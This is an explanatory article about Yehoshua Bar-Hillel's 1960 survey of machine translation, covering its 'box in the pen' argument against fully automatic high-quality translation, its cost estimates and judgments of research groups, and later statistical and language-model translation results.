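# Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey of machine translation

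## How the survey came to be written

*The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, is a critical survey of the first decade of research on machine translation (MT), the translation of one human language into another by computer, with or without human help. Bar-Hillel was a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. The US Office of Naval Research sponsored the work. The first version, a technical report dated 15 February 1959 and titled *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (the 1959 report), covers only the United States and Great Britain. Bar-Hillel then revised and enlarged it for the first volume of *Advances in Computers* (the 1960 survey).

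Bar-Hillel's main conclusion was that many researchers were still pursuing the wrong goal, fully automatic, high-quality translation (FAHQT, or FAHQMT in the 1959 report). This meant machine output as good as an average qualified translator's, with no human editing. He held that translators often need extra-linguistic knowledge (knowledge of the world rather than of words and grammar), and that nobody knew how to give it to a computer. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", which a reader understands only by knowing that a toy box fits in a playpen and not in a writing pen. He wanted machines and human editors to share the work. He also judged about twenty research groups by name.

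The MT researcher Sergei Nirenburg wrote in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation* (1996) that every student of the field knows Bar-Hillel's name. He credited Bar-Hillel with the "first set of sober assessments" at a time of general enthusiasm, and attributed his fame to correct forecasts of where the field would get stuck. But he added that people remember only a small fraction of what Bar-Hillel thought. The survey is more than seventy pages long, and the argument about the word "pen" fills a few pages at the end. Much of the rest is about money, methods and people.

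### Bar-Hillel's earlier work on machine translation

Research on MT in the United States began in earnest with a memorandum that Warren Weaver, a director at the Rockefeller Foundation, sent to about two hundred acquaintances in July 1949. The historian John Hutchins describes its four suggestions in *First Steps in Mechanical Translation* (1997). Weaver hoped that neighboring words could resolve polysemy, where one word has several meanings that need different translations. He thought that the logical element in written language might make translation formally solvable, and that the statistical methods of wartime code-breaking might also apply to it. He was most hopeful about finding a universal structure beneath all languages. Several later groups pursued the related idea of an interlingua, an intermediate language, natural or artificial, through which all translations pass.

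In May 1951 the Research Laboratory of Electronics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hired Bar-Hillel for the first full-time post in machine translation (MT) anywhere. Hutchins points out in *Looking back to 1952* that the job was to review the prospects and make recommendations, not to do research. Bar-Hillel therefore surveyed the field from the start. That October he toured the few American sites working on MT, and he wrote up the results in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951).

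Bar-Hillel already ruled out accurate translation without human help for the foreseeable future, because no method existed for a machine to choose among a word's meanings. So he asked what a human partner should do. A pre-editor who knew the source language (the one to translate from) would prepare the text for the machine, and a post-editor who knew the target language (the one to translate into) would correct the output. This arrangement was attractive because neither editor had to know both languages, and people who did were scarce.

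Bar-Hillel maintained that a post-editor could quickly pick out the right English sentence from all the possible ones, provided the machine had first sorted out the grammar and the word order. The job looked hopeless at first sight, because a German sentence of 25 words, with two English translations for each word, gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible English sentences. To let readers try it, he printed a sample in which each word of a German sentence was replaced by a column of English alternatives. The sample was a simulation, and no computer had yet translated anything.

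He also organized the first conference on MT, held at MIT from 17 to 20 June 1952. In his opening address, *Mechanical Translation* (1952), he counted five independent groups, with himself as one and the linguist Erwin Reifler in Seattle as another. He said that machine translation "means no more than mechanical aids to translation." He thought the research worth doing even if no partnership of human and machine could yet compete with a human translator, because machines would get cheaper and human labor would probably get more expensive. According to Hutchins, the other participants shared these modest aims, and none imagined fully automatic translation of nearly human quality. Much of what Bar-Hillel told the field in 1959 and 1960 therefore repeated what its founders had agreed on in 1952.

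At the end of the conference, Léon Dostert of Georgetown University proposed building a pilot system early to show the world that MT was practical. He set up a collaboration with IBM, and in January 1954 the two institutions gave the first demonstration of translation by a program running on a computer. Until then, researchers had only simulated the process by hand or with punched cards. Hutchins calls the Georgetown-IBM system, despite its limitations, a major catalyst for the next decade of research. He also holds it partly responsible for shifting the aim of much later work toward "perfect" general-purpose systems. Bar-Hillel thought it likely that the Soviet government had noticed the demonstration too, since large-scale research began there in January 1955.

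Bar-Hillel returned to Israel in July 1953 and left the MIT work to Victor Yngve. In June 1958 he organized a group in Jerusalem with three part-time assistants. The 1959 report was the group's first technical report.

### The field in 1958

By then most American groups were working on translation from Russian into English. Bar-Hillel attributed this to the importance of Russian scientific, technical and intelligence material to American science and security, and noted that government and military agencies supplied most, if not all, of the money. The simplest kind of translation available was word-by-word, in which the machine looks up each word in turn without analyzing the sentence. With effort, a reader who knew the subject could usually get the gist of a scientific paper from it.

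Bar-Hillel estimated that in June 1952 machine translation research occupied the equivalent of about three full-time workers worldwide and cost not much more than $10,000 a year. He was probably the only person then giving more than half his time to it. For 1958, he estimated the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and spending of $3 million, half of it in the United States.

Many of these numbers are guesses. In an appendix he tabulated the staff and budget of each group as of 1 April 1959, disclaimed responsibility for their accuracy, and put a question mark wherever he was purely guessing. He gave budgets for only four groups: the National Bureau of Standards ($25,000), Wayne State University ($40,000), the University of California at Berkeley ($40,500) and his own in Jerusalem ($4,000). Together they come to $109,500, less than 4 percent of the $3 million. He had no staff or budget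 figures for the individual Soviet groups, and his Soviet total, $1.5 million with a question mark, is identical to his American total. The American staff numbers are firmer, though the entries add up to 168 people and he gives a total of 150. Even if he overestimated the 1958 workforce by a factor of two, it still grew more than thirtyfold in the six years after 1952.

### How he gathered his evidence

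Two other reviews had appeared in 1958, and Bar-Hillel thought neither was critical enough. The one from the RAND Corporation, a California research organization that had its own MT group, was excellent but short. The other, from the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, relied too heavily on what the researchers said about themselves. To see for himself, he visited almost every major MT center in the United States during October and the first week of November 1958, and he also talked with members of the two British groups. On 13 November he gave an oral briefing to representatives of government and military agencies and promised them a written version.

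A week later, on 20 November, Bar-Hillel sent a circular letter to all the American groups asking for the number, names and qualifications of their staff, their budget and their plans for the near future. He explained that he had usually not asked for these details in person because he wanted to spend the short visits on approach and method. Answers came in over December and January. Some groups were less forthcoming, and he filled the gaps from memory and printed reports. He also read the major publications and as many progress reports and internal memoranda as he could get. His judgments of method therefore rest mainly on conversation and reading. Officials had heard his impressions before he collected the statistics.

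Bar-Hillel acknowledged gaps in his research. A "personal mishap" kept him from visiting Seattle, where Reifler ran one of the oldest and largest groups, and that group's 600-page report of February 1959 had not reached him when he wrote the 1960 survey in April. At Georgetown he failed to meet the head of one of the four subgroups. His "rather restricted" Russian was a more awkward limit, since most of the systems under review translated from Russian. One Georgetown subgroup claimed to have achieved fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT), but he had not attended its demonstration and relied on someone else's comparison of the output with the original.

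Bar-Hillel had the least evidence about Soviet research. In February 1959 he declined to discuss it, saying that he had not visited the Soviet Union. Two months later he wrote a long section on it, still without having visited. He relied on English translations of Soviet publications and took much of the factual information from two of them, a conference talk by V. Yu. Rozentsveyg and a booklet by D. Yu. Panov, both of whom worked in Soviet MT groups. He also had unpublished reports by Anthony Oettinger, head of the Harvard MT group, who had visited Soviet MT centers in August 1958.

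Bar-Hillel knew that the translations could contain mistakes. In a note to the 1959 report, he says that a human translator turned a Soviet paper on Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, into one on "Hegel's theorem." Russian spells both names with an initial G. He also spent hours puzzling over a remark about applying the theory of numbers to grammar before he worked out that the author had meant the theory of sets. He thought the translations were generally good but advised using them with care.

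### The two versions compared

The two texts share most of their wording and differ mainly in what Bar-Hillel was prepared to recommend. In the 1959 report he interrupts his review of the groups to plead for cooperation. He writes that too many of them were doing the same work on Russian and that "at least fifty percent of the current research effort is wasted," because people were rediscovering known results by much the same methods or repeating old failures. He concedes that this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to document, so the figure is best read as the impression of a well-informed visitor. He then names groups that kept their results to themselves and one that seemed to think it had little to learn from the others.

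Bar-Hillel ends the 1959 report with ten theses and proposals. Several restate his view that sponsors should support basic linguistics for its own sake, and that MT research proper should for now be limited to supplying translators with mechanical aids and improving them. He also asks for high priority for a reliable print reader, because typing Russian text into a computer by hand was expensive, and for a special-purpose translation computer that could produce either material for a post-editor or a rough translation to be used as it was.

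The remaining proposals are about organization. Bar-Hillel expected the research groups' failure to pool their knowledge to delay the first commercial translation center by two or three years. As a remedy, he had no strong preference between one large research center and an agreement among the existing groups to divide the work, and he thought the agencies funding the research could bring about the necessary cooperation.

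Bar-Hillel proposed a series of seminars for the summer of 1959, each lasting about a month, under a body such as the National Science Foundation. One or two leading members of every group doing practical work would take up a specific problem, agree on the one or two most promising methods, and decide who should work out the details. He wanted a computer and programmers on hand to check some groups' claims that they had already solved certain problems. He also proposed that one or two universities run a one-year course for graduates who wanted to become machine translation researchers, programmers or post-editors. The course would start that September, or a year later if time was short.

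The 1960 survey omits all of this. In it, Bar-Hillel calls the overlap among groups "unnecessarily high" and mentions costly repetition, but he gives no percentage and says that this is not the place for recommendations. He does not explain the omissions. Proposals about spending public money perhaps belonged in a report to the agency that had paid for it, and a plan for the summer of 1959 would have been out of date by the time the volume appeared.

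Bar-Hillel also toned down some of his criticism. In the 1959 report he complains that researchers had spent valuable time on statistics "of no possible impact on MT at all," but in the 1960 survey he writes that the impact is "by no means evident." His forecast for commercial translation centers became more definite, changing from within "a few years" to three to five years.

In 1960 Bar-Hillel described his argument against fully automatic, high-quality translation (FAHQT) more cautiously than he had in 1959, but drew a stronger conclusion from it. In 1959 he announced a "proof" that FAHQT was not feasible, though the first of his ten theses allowed that it might be attainable if someone built machines with "quasi-human intelligence, knowledge and knowledgeability." By 1960 he was calling the proof an "almost full-fledged demonstration," but he now ruled out FAHQT "not only in the near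 future but altogether."

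## Why it rejected fully automatic, high-quality translation

In fully automatic, high-quality translation (FAHQT), Bar-Hillel objected only to the combination of full automation and high quality. His standard of quality was the work of an average qualified translator, not perfection. Such a translator makes some mistakes that even a poor machine would avoid, so he explained that he was "comparing averages only."

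Bar-Hillel thought that full automation and high quality were each attainable without the other. Low-quality automatic translation, in his view, was already possible for certain pairs of languages and would serve many purposes, and a machine and an editor together could produce high-quality translations. But he doubted that scientists would accept translations worse than the human average at the time, which many of them already found too low.

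### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel made his argument against fully automatic, high-quality translation in the survey's third appendix. In his example, a boy called Little John finds the toy box he has been looking for, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure for small children. Anyone who knows English well enough picks the enclosure without thinking, but he claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

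Bar-Hillel pointed out that the machine has to work out what the English word means before it can look for a foreign one, unless the target language has a single word for both meanings. The problem is therefore not strictly one of translation. He also didn't count every choice between words as a serious ambiguity. A Soviet author, L. I. Zhirkov, had argued that a machine would have trouble choosing between two Russian words for "violet," *lilovy* and *fioletovy*. Bar-Hillel agreed, but he couldn't see what harm an arbitrary choice would do in a scientific text, whereas choosing the wrong sense of "pen" makes the translation false.

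His argument has four premises:

1. Some plain sentences contain an ambiguous word and still have only one sensible meaning for any reader.
2. Readers find that meaning by using extra-linguistic knowledge, in this case the relative sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens.
3. No program has such knowledge, and nobody can supply it.
4. Sentences of this kind occur in the texts that people need to translate.

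If all four are true, a machine cannot match a human translator on those texts unless an editor helps it.

It is hard to dispute that such sentences exist, though Bar-Hillel wrote only that the author "almost certainly" means a playpen, because the story might be a fairy tale or a dream in which a box could fit inside a writing pen. Readers make a very safe guess based on what is normally true, and a machine would only need to guess as well as they do.

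Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, adds that besides knowing the sizes, the reader must reason that an object inside another is normally the smaller of the two.

### Whether the surrounding words are enough

Warren Weaver's 1949 memorandum had suggested an easier way to settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, which was to let the machine also see N words on either side of it. Weaver wrote that if N is large enough, one can decide the meaning "unambiguously." He reasoned that the middle word of a book is unambiguous to somebody who has read the whole book, provided that the author wrote well enough to communicate at all. Abraham Kaplan of the RAND Corporation soon studied the practical question of how small N could be.

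Bar-Hillel accepted Weaver's reasoning for intelligent readers but thought Weaver was wrong to apply it to computers. He thought almost every later author on machine translation had repeated the mistake. A longer stretch of text doesn't give a machine the knowledge that a reader brings to it. Léon Dostert of Georgetown had listed seven kinds of evidence for determining a word's meaning, and according to Bar-Hillel none of them worked for "pen."

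He made the same point in passing with another pair of sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen." A program that chose the French word for "pen" by checking whether "inkstand" was nearby would write *plume*, the writing pen, both times, and would be wrong the second time. The two sentences contain exactly the same words, so a list of neighboring words is not enough to distinguish them.

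The reversed inkstand sentence is a better example than the famous story about Little John, because the association between its words points to the wrong meaning of "pen". In the Little John story, "little" and "toy" suggest children, so a program could choose the meaning "playpen" from that association without knowing anything about sizes.

### The universal encyclopedia

When Bar-Hillel presented this argument to colleagues, they first asked why one couldn't simply give the machine the knowledge. He answered that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical." The number of facts people know is in a certain sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People don't store all these facts in memory but infer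 them when they need them.

Bar-Hillel's chair example shows that nobody could write down everything a reader knows, but this proves less than he needed, because a program that can compare numbers doesn't need such a list. He conceded that a machine might perform the same inferences, but thought there was no "serious proposal" for making it perform them in the circumstances in which an intelligent person would. To understand the sentence about Little John, the machine would have to pick out size as the relevant fact from everything true of boxes and pens. This was a strong objection to the programs of 1960, but it doesn't show that nobody would ever find a way.

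### "The foreseeable future" or never

Bar-Hillel was inconsistent about whether FAHQT was impossible permanently or only for the time being. His claim about every "imaginable" program rules it out permanently, as does his statement elsewhere in the survey that it is unattainable "altogether." But the appendix opens by calling it a dream that will not come true "in the foreseeable future," and he repeats that phrase after presenting the argument. In the survey's conclusion he says only that nobody knows "at present" how to build machines with the necessary knowledge. In 1959 he had taken the near future to mean "within five years or so."

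Macklovitch distinguishes two interpretations of Bar-Hillel's argument. In the narrow one, Bar-Hillel was refuting the research groups then trying to do without editors, and Macklovitch considers that argument logically impeccable. In the broad one, he was ruling out fully automatic, high-quality translation forever. Macklovitch believes Bar-Hillel meant the second, and cites an even more pessimistic article from 1962.

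Bar-Hillel's broad claim that FAHQT was unattainable is weakest on learning machines, because he did not examine them even though he thought no other kind had a chance. He predicted that the MIT group would have to start studying learning machines if it kept pursuing FAHQT. He did not believe that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word," would ever produce high-quality translations consistently, which leaves open whether machines able to learn could. Yet at the end of the survey he wrote that he had left aside speculation about a breakthrough by learning machines, "exciting as they are in themselves."

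### How often such sentences occur

Bar-Hillel admitted that he had "no idea how often" sentences like the one about the pen occur. He was willing to assume that they were rare in certain scientific texts, and that a whole article might contain none. He thought the frequency made no difference, because a translation service that promises human quality needs a post-editor as long as such sentences sometimes occur. Macklovitch agrees that one case is enough under the narrow interpretation, because a system that needs an editor even once is no longer fully automatic. Bar-Hillel offered to invent Russian sentences, or find printed ones, that would defeat any group's program, but the examples in the appendix are English sentences of his own.

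Bar-Hillel's argument from the word "pen" doesn't fit the standard he had set. If high quality means the work of average human translators, who also make mistakes, a machine could occasionally misread "pen" and still meet that standard, depending on how often it made errors and how serious they were. His best defense is that readers may not notice a mistake in a smooth translation, which was also why he opposed settling for output that was correct "95%" of the time.

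Ambiguity is rarely a problem in some kinds of text. Macklovitch mentions Canada's METEO system, which translated weather forecasts, as a case where the narrow range of language kept ambiguity manageable. Other organizations got a similar effect by restricting the language used in their technical documents.

Bar-Hillel was less confident about narrowing the subject. One common method was the idioglossary, a dictionary for a single field in which most words have only one translation. He worried that it would produce errors the post-editor might have no chance to correct. A Russian word that almost always has the same English equivalent in chemical papers will occasionally mean something else, and the machine will then print a sentence that makes sense but is wrong. He knew of no serious attempt to test the method, and he wanted one before anybody claimed that it produced high-quality translations.

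### The 80% fallacy

Idioglossaries and neighboring words did remove a lot of ambiguity. Bar-Hillel thought that the numbers gave people a false idea of how much was left. Take a Russian sentence of 20 words, in which eight words have one English rendering each, eight have two and four have four. That is an average of two renderings per word. If we ignore word order, the number of possible English versions is

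1⁸ × 2⁸ × 4⁴ = 65,536.

If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves the other four with three renderings each, 3⁴ = 81 versions remain. The program has eliminated 99.9 percent of the possibilities, but a random choice among the remaining versions would have only a 1 in 81 chance of being right.

Counting yes-or-no decisions is a fairer way to measure the remaining work. Choosing one version out of 65,536 takes 16 decisions, since 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and choosing one out of 81 still takes more than six. So about 40 percent of the decisions remain, and the program has already used the easy evidence.

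Bar-Hillel compared this to what others had called the "80% fallacy," the assumption that the last 20 percent of a task will take a quarter of the effort of the first 80 percent. He expected the last 20 percent to take many times the effort of the first part, and a few percent to be "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort."

Bar-Hillel's estimate for the methods of the time was worse than his illustration: at least five or six words in an average 20-word sentence from a Russian scientific article would keep more than one possible rendering. With three renderings for each word, the sentence would have 243 or 729 versions. He said he was speaking "rather dogmatically" and gave no measurements. In 1951 he had used similar arithmetic to reassure people, arguing that a human editor could quickly find the right sentence among 34 million. In both cases, the number of combinations is a poor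 guide to difficulty.

### Attempts to supply the knowledge

By 1995 researchers had spent decades trying to build the knowledge in by hand. Nirenburg's group at New Mexico State University based its work on an ontology, a structured model of the world that a program can use to interpret a text. Nirenburg shared all of Bar-Hillel's premises and agreed that a complete database of world knowledge was unattainable. But he held that researchers could build a useful model of the world even if it had gaps and nobody could prove it correct. This is a good reply to the demand for a universal encyclopedia, because a machine needs only a few facts to understand the sentence about the pen. It left open how many other sentences a partial model would cover.

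Macklovitch, writing for the same symposium, thought the answer was very few. He allowed that systems able to draw some inferences might have proved Bar-Hillel wrong "at least in a narrow sense." But every such system documented or demonstrated was more or less a toy, and none had been shown to work on unrestricted text. Bar-Hillel had ruled out such successes in advance by refusing to count an ad hoc procedure "whose futility would show itself in the next example."

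Nirenburg wrote that the quality of a system's output had depended less on its method than on how much work people had put into describing the languages, and that the best commercial products relied on huge handmade dictionaries and grammars. Statistical methods, which learn from collections of translated texts, were then becoming popular, but he expected the open-endedness of language to stop them.

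He also mentioned a reason to doubt that forecast. The best chess programs used little knowledge of strategy, yet they already competed with grandmasters and had displaced programs designed to imitate human reasoning. He said statistical methods, if they succeeded, might displace hand-built translation systems in the same way, and they later largely did.

### Language models

The large language models of 2025 and 2026 learn to predict words from enormous amounts of text and pick up much of their knowledge of the world along the way, so nobody had to write the encyclopedia by hand. No one seems to have published a trial of these models on Bar-Hillel's sentence or on "The inkstand was in the pen." A correct answer would not prove much, since both sentences have been in print with their explanation for more than sixty years. New sentences that pose the same kind of problem are a better test.

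Researchers have used a set of Chinese sentences that require common sense to translate into English. In one example from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), a verb that literally means "eat up" has to become "destroy" because its object is an enemy division. In another, the grammar is ambiguous, and the translator has to realize that a healthy doctor is performing surgery, not undergoing it.

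Models that reason at length before answering handle only some of these better. *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 beat the company's GPT-4o on the ambiguous words, by 2.00 and 3.89 points on two automatic measures of translation quality. On the grammatical ambiguities, conventional models did better than the reasoning models, which tended to make things up when a sentence had little context. These scores measure the quality of whole translations, so they don't show how often a model chose the right meaning.

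*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often models chose the right words from context. On 100 pairs of test items, GPT-4o was right 86 percent of the time with the simplest instructions and 96 percent when told to reason step by step. The older GPT-4 improved less, from 89 to 92 percent. Both models are well behind the best of 2026, but they could usually choose the right word from context, which Bar-Hillel said no imaginable program would do.

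Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, kept nine models from relying on remembered examples by giving 150 familiar Chinese nouns new meanings, so that the word for "programmer" might now mean "apple." The models then translated sentences containing these nouns. When the prompt said only that a word "may mean" its new definition, the task resembled choosing between two dictionary entries. The models used the new meaning in 75 percent of the sentences that suited it and in 39 percent of those that suited the old one. The plausibility of each meaning clearly affected their choices, but not reliably. Some prompts told the models to follow the new definition regardless, so not all of the 39 percent were mistakes.

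Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) tested reliability in *Last Translation Benchmark* by asking volunteers for passages that most leading systems mistranslate, each with a correct human translation and rules for checking the machine's version. One of the 3,456 examples is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." A reader infers that the nurses are men, but all the leading systems used a feminine word in Czech. In another example, most models translated a scientific "paper" into German as *Papier*, the material, which is the same kind of mistake as choosing the wrong meaning of "pen."

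On 911 of the hardest text examples, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 42 percent. The human translations passed almost every time, but volunteers could submit an example only if their own translation passed. Zouhar and colleagues labeled many difficulties as matters of knowledge, but most of these involved culture, social conventions or slang. Their categories do not include the relative sizes of everyday objects.

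The models often failed to use knowledge they had. When Zouhar and colleagues showed them the checking rules in advance, the average pass rate rose from 7 to 90 percent, though some rules gave away the answer, such as one stating that "babka" meant a pastry in that sentence. When the models had to write their own rules first, the rate reached only 13 percent. Bar-Hillel used the eight chairs to describe a similar difficulty, that of getting a machine to make the right inference at the right moment.

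These failures do not show that the models fall short of an average translator. In a smaller comparison, 22 people fluent in both languages rated translations of 317 examples. Before they saw the checking rules, they gave the human translations 81 points out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77. Afterward, the scores were 91 and 68. So the raters had missed many of the machine's errors until they saw the rules, which is the danger Bar-Hillel saw in smooth translations. Zouhar and colleagues chose their examples because machines fail on them, and they do not estimate how common such passages are in ordinary text, which Bar-Hillel didn't know either.

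## What it said of the methods and the research groups

Bar-Hillel had ruled out fully automatic, high-quality translation, so he judged the methods of the day by whether they would help a machine and a post-editor, working together, to compete with human translators on cost. Once such a partnership was operating commercially, programmers could give the machine every task it did more efficiently than the editor. He expected the editor's share of the work to shrink but not to disappear.

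### The cost of the partnership

Human translators in the United States charged between 1 and 3 cents a word for Russian-to-English work. The best figures for machine translation came from Harvard, where Anthony Oettinger's group had built a large automatic dictionary for word-by-word translation. It produced 17 words a minute on the UNIVAC I computer and about 25 on its successor. That was four to six times as fast as an expert translator, but an hour on the newer computer cost 100 times as much as an hour of the translator's time. The machine's output therefore cost roughly 17 times as much per word, not including editing.

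Vincent Giuliano of the Harvard group estimated that a bigger computer with a new optical memory disc could work 20 to 40 times as fast, after about three programmer-years of rewriting. Because the bigger computer was more expensive to run, word-by-word output would still cost slightly more than a finished human translation, and turning that output into ordinary English would take nearly as much work as translating from scratch. Bar-Hillel concluded that no unsubsidized service was likely to rely on an automatic dictionary alone in the next five years or so, and that the partnership between machine and editor needed programs that did more of the editor's work.

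Bar-Hillel thought that editing was unlikely to cost less than half as much as human translation in the near future. Typing the Russian text onto punched cards cost about another half a cent a word. If a human translator charged 1 cent a word, editing and typing would use up the whole cent and leave nothing to pay for the computer. At 3 cents, they would leave 1 cent. This is why he thought a print reader essential, since it might reduce the cost of input to a twentieth of a cent a word. In a note to the 1959 report, he called the estimate behind that figure "doubtless highly speculative."

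Bar-Hillel forecast commercial translation centers within three to five years. He expected them to compete on cost after a short period of subsidy and to save a great deal of bilingual labor. He assumed a computer twice as cost-effective as the IBM 709, the new memory disc, a program that pooled what all the groups knew, and two to three years of work on input and output. He admitted that his belief was "somewhat irrational," because nobody had properly evaluated many of the factors. He had no measurements of editing costs, the largest item in the calculation.

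He praised the Harvard group for exploring word-by-word translation more thoroughly than anyone before, and for its work on compiling dictionaries. The dictionary was a valuable research tool, and it could produce rough translations in a military operation, when speed mattered most and translators were scarce. But he suspected that the group distrusted other people's results too much. In the 1959 report he had found it "quite amazing" that the group was still doing almost nothing but word-by-word translation, a remark he left out in 1960. Hutchins (2001), in *Machine translation over fifty years*, describes the group's dictionary as a forerunner of the computer dictionaries that translators now use.

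### Smooth guesses and "fail-safe" output

Many groups had given up on perfect automatic translation and settled for smooth, complete text that was right "95%" of the time, a figure that was a slogan rather than a measurement. A program could reach this goal by printing the most frequent translation of any word it had failed to resolve, or by using rules of grammar and meaning that usually worked. Bar-Hillel thought this was the wrong compromise because it would produce poor translation "in a misleading and soothing disguise," and a reader might act on a mistake without suspecting one.

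Bar-Hillel preferred safer output, even if it looked worse. Where the program could not determine the correct translation, he thought it should print the alternatives or leave the sentence ungrammatical for the post-editor to resolve. Where it printed a single grammatical sentence, that sentence should be "fail-safe." He took the slogan from Oettinger and used it to mean as reliable as an average translator's work. The machine should never choose a word on frequency alone, even if the frequencies were accurate, but it could show the frequencies to the post-editor if they could be collected cheaply.

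The 2026 tests with human raters showed that his warning was sound. The remedy is harder to apply, because a program can flag an ambiguity only where it detects one. If its dictionary lists only one of a word's two meanings, the program will print that one without a flag, even where the other is correct. An editor can also handle only a limited number of alternatives, and Bar-Hillel had no estimate of that number.

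Software can now supply some of the missing warnings. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), some evaluation programs mark the parts of a translation that contain errors. On some evaluation tasks, language models agreed with human judges as well as the judges agreed with one another, which is a modest standard because the judges were not very consistent.

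### The empirical approach and statistics

The strongest supporters of the empirical approach were at the RAND Corporation, led by David Hays and his consultant Kenneth Harper. They worked out a dictionary and rules by hand from about 30,000 words of Russian, tested both on another sample of the same size, made corrections and went on to the next sample. After six rounds they had worked mainly on the dictionary and on problems such as how to translate Russian prepositions. They had only just begun on grammar, and planned to study hundreds of thousands of pairs of neighboring words, and then triplets.

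Bar-Hillel considered this wasteful. Existing grammars and dictionaries had faults, but their compilers had drawn on far more text than RAND ever would, so he thought it made more sense to start from these works and correct them. "Russian is not Kwakiutl," he wrote, referring to an indigenous language of Canada's Pacific coast that had no such tradition of scholarship. He also thought that inventing difficult sentences tested a rule faster than collecting additional ordinary ones. He argued that physicists proposed theories freely and then tried to refute them, rather than deriving them from accumulated observations.

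A report that Bar-Hillel attributed to Harper's influence had already answered this last point by giving little weight to invented counterexamples that occurred in no actual text. He left readers to judge that answer. It has some force for a commercial service, because a rule that fails only on sentences nobody writes makes no extra work for the editor. But RAND's samples were small, and an invented sentence could reveal a common construction missing from them.

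Bar-Hillel was just as skeptical about counting words. He thought the enthusiasm for it was left over from the early 1950s, when many people expected the statistical theory of communication to solve most problems of language. When the new group at Wayne State University announced that it would use modern statistical techniques, he said he was not quite sure what that meant. He had little evidence to judge by. Wilks (1993) mentions a 1956 article that proposed statistical translation but contained virtually no experiments.

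Statistical translation then vanished for almost thirty years, as Hutchins, in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, recounts, until IBM revived it at the end of the 1980s. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, describe the IBM method. To translate a French sentence F, the program looks for the English sentence E that makes this product as large as possible:

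Pr(E) × Pr(F | E)

The first factor is the probability of the English sentence E on its own, estimated from how often pairs of words occur together. The second is the probability that a translator given E would produce the French sentence F. This depends on which French words translate each English word, how many there are, and where they appear in the sentence.

Brown and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. In one experiment they used 40,000 pairs of sentences and gave the program no information about either language. The program started by treating all 9,000 French words as equally likely translations of each of the 9,000 English words. It found that "the" usually becomes *le* or *la*. It also found that the most likely translation of "hear" was *bravo*, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!"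 where French speakers shout "Bravo!" A conventional dictionary would probably omit this translation, which would be a bad guess outside parliament.

The IBM system used no grammar rules, yet Hutchins reports that almost half of the phrases it translated were acceptable, which surprised most researchers. Brown and colleagues believed that the real obstacles to the method had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text, not the theoretical objections raised at the time. They had about 100 million words of English, whereas RAND's collection of Russian articles in 1958 had 227,752 words.

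Bar-Hillel's criticism of statistical methods was therefore right for those of 1959 but wrong in general. IBM's program chose words by frequency, which he said a machine should never do, and it worked better than he thought possible. Neural translation systems and large language models took the statistical approach further, also without a grammar written by people. Their success is weaker evidence for RAND's procedure, in which people still wrote the rules.

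### Grammar first

Victor Yngve's group at MIT still wanted fully automatic, high-quality translation and thought it required a complete analysis of both languages. Bar-Hillel respected the group for understanding how hard this was, and expected its research to be valuable to linguistics whether or not it helped translation. He regretted that the group was reluctant to publish incomplete results, because others were probably repeating its work.

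He had once hoped for a mechanical method of analyzing sentences himself. In 1953 he published one based on an idea of the Polish logician Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz, and an appendix to the survey explains it and why he gave it up. Each word gets a category, and neighboring categories cancel much like fractions. There are two basic categories, `n` for a noun-like expression and `s` for a sentence. A verb such as "slept" is `n\s`, which means that it needs an `n` on its left and the two together make an `s`. An adjective is `n/n`, because it needs an `n` on its right and the result is another `n`. The adverb "soundly" is `(n\s)\(n\s)`, since it follows a verb and makes a longer verb phrase. "Little John slept soundly" then works out as follows:

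```
Little   John   slept   soundly
n/n      n      n\s     (n\s)\(n\s)
n               n\s     (n\s)\(n\s)
n               n\s
s
```

"Little" combines with "John," "slept" combines with "soundly," and the two results combine into a sentence. A computer would have to try the steps in every order, because some orders fail to combine all the words. If it combined "John" and "slept" first, it would get an `s` (sentence) that neither "Little" nor "soundly" could join.

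The number of possibilities grows quickly when words have several categories. Even with a short list of categories, "Paul thought that John slept soundly" has 36 starting lines, which yield four different structures. In one of these, "that John" is a phrase like "that man," a reading Bar-Hillel found grammatical but wildly implausible. He feared that a computer might need trillions of operations for a 30-word sentence.

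"He looked it up" revealed a deeper problem. In "He looked up the table," the word "up" turns "looked" into a verb that takes an object. Its category is therefore `(n\s)\((n\s)/n)`, and the sentence cancels to `s`. But in "He looked it up" the categories come in this order:

```
He   looked   it   up
n    n\s      n    (n\s)\((n\s)/n)
```

Now "up" must have a verb directly on its left, but the word there is "it". "He" and "looked" can combine, but then nothing else can. The method assumes that the parts of a phrase are next to each other, but here "it" separates "looked" from "up".

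Giving "up" a second category that joins it to "it" first would make the sentence cancel, but with the wrong structure, and "He slept it up" would also be accepted. Bar-Hillel had met the same difficulty with "Playing cards is fun," where every repair he knew of produced false analyses of other sentences. The example therefore shows that patching the list of categories would not give a true account of English, though it does not prove that no list could accept the sentence.

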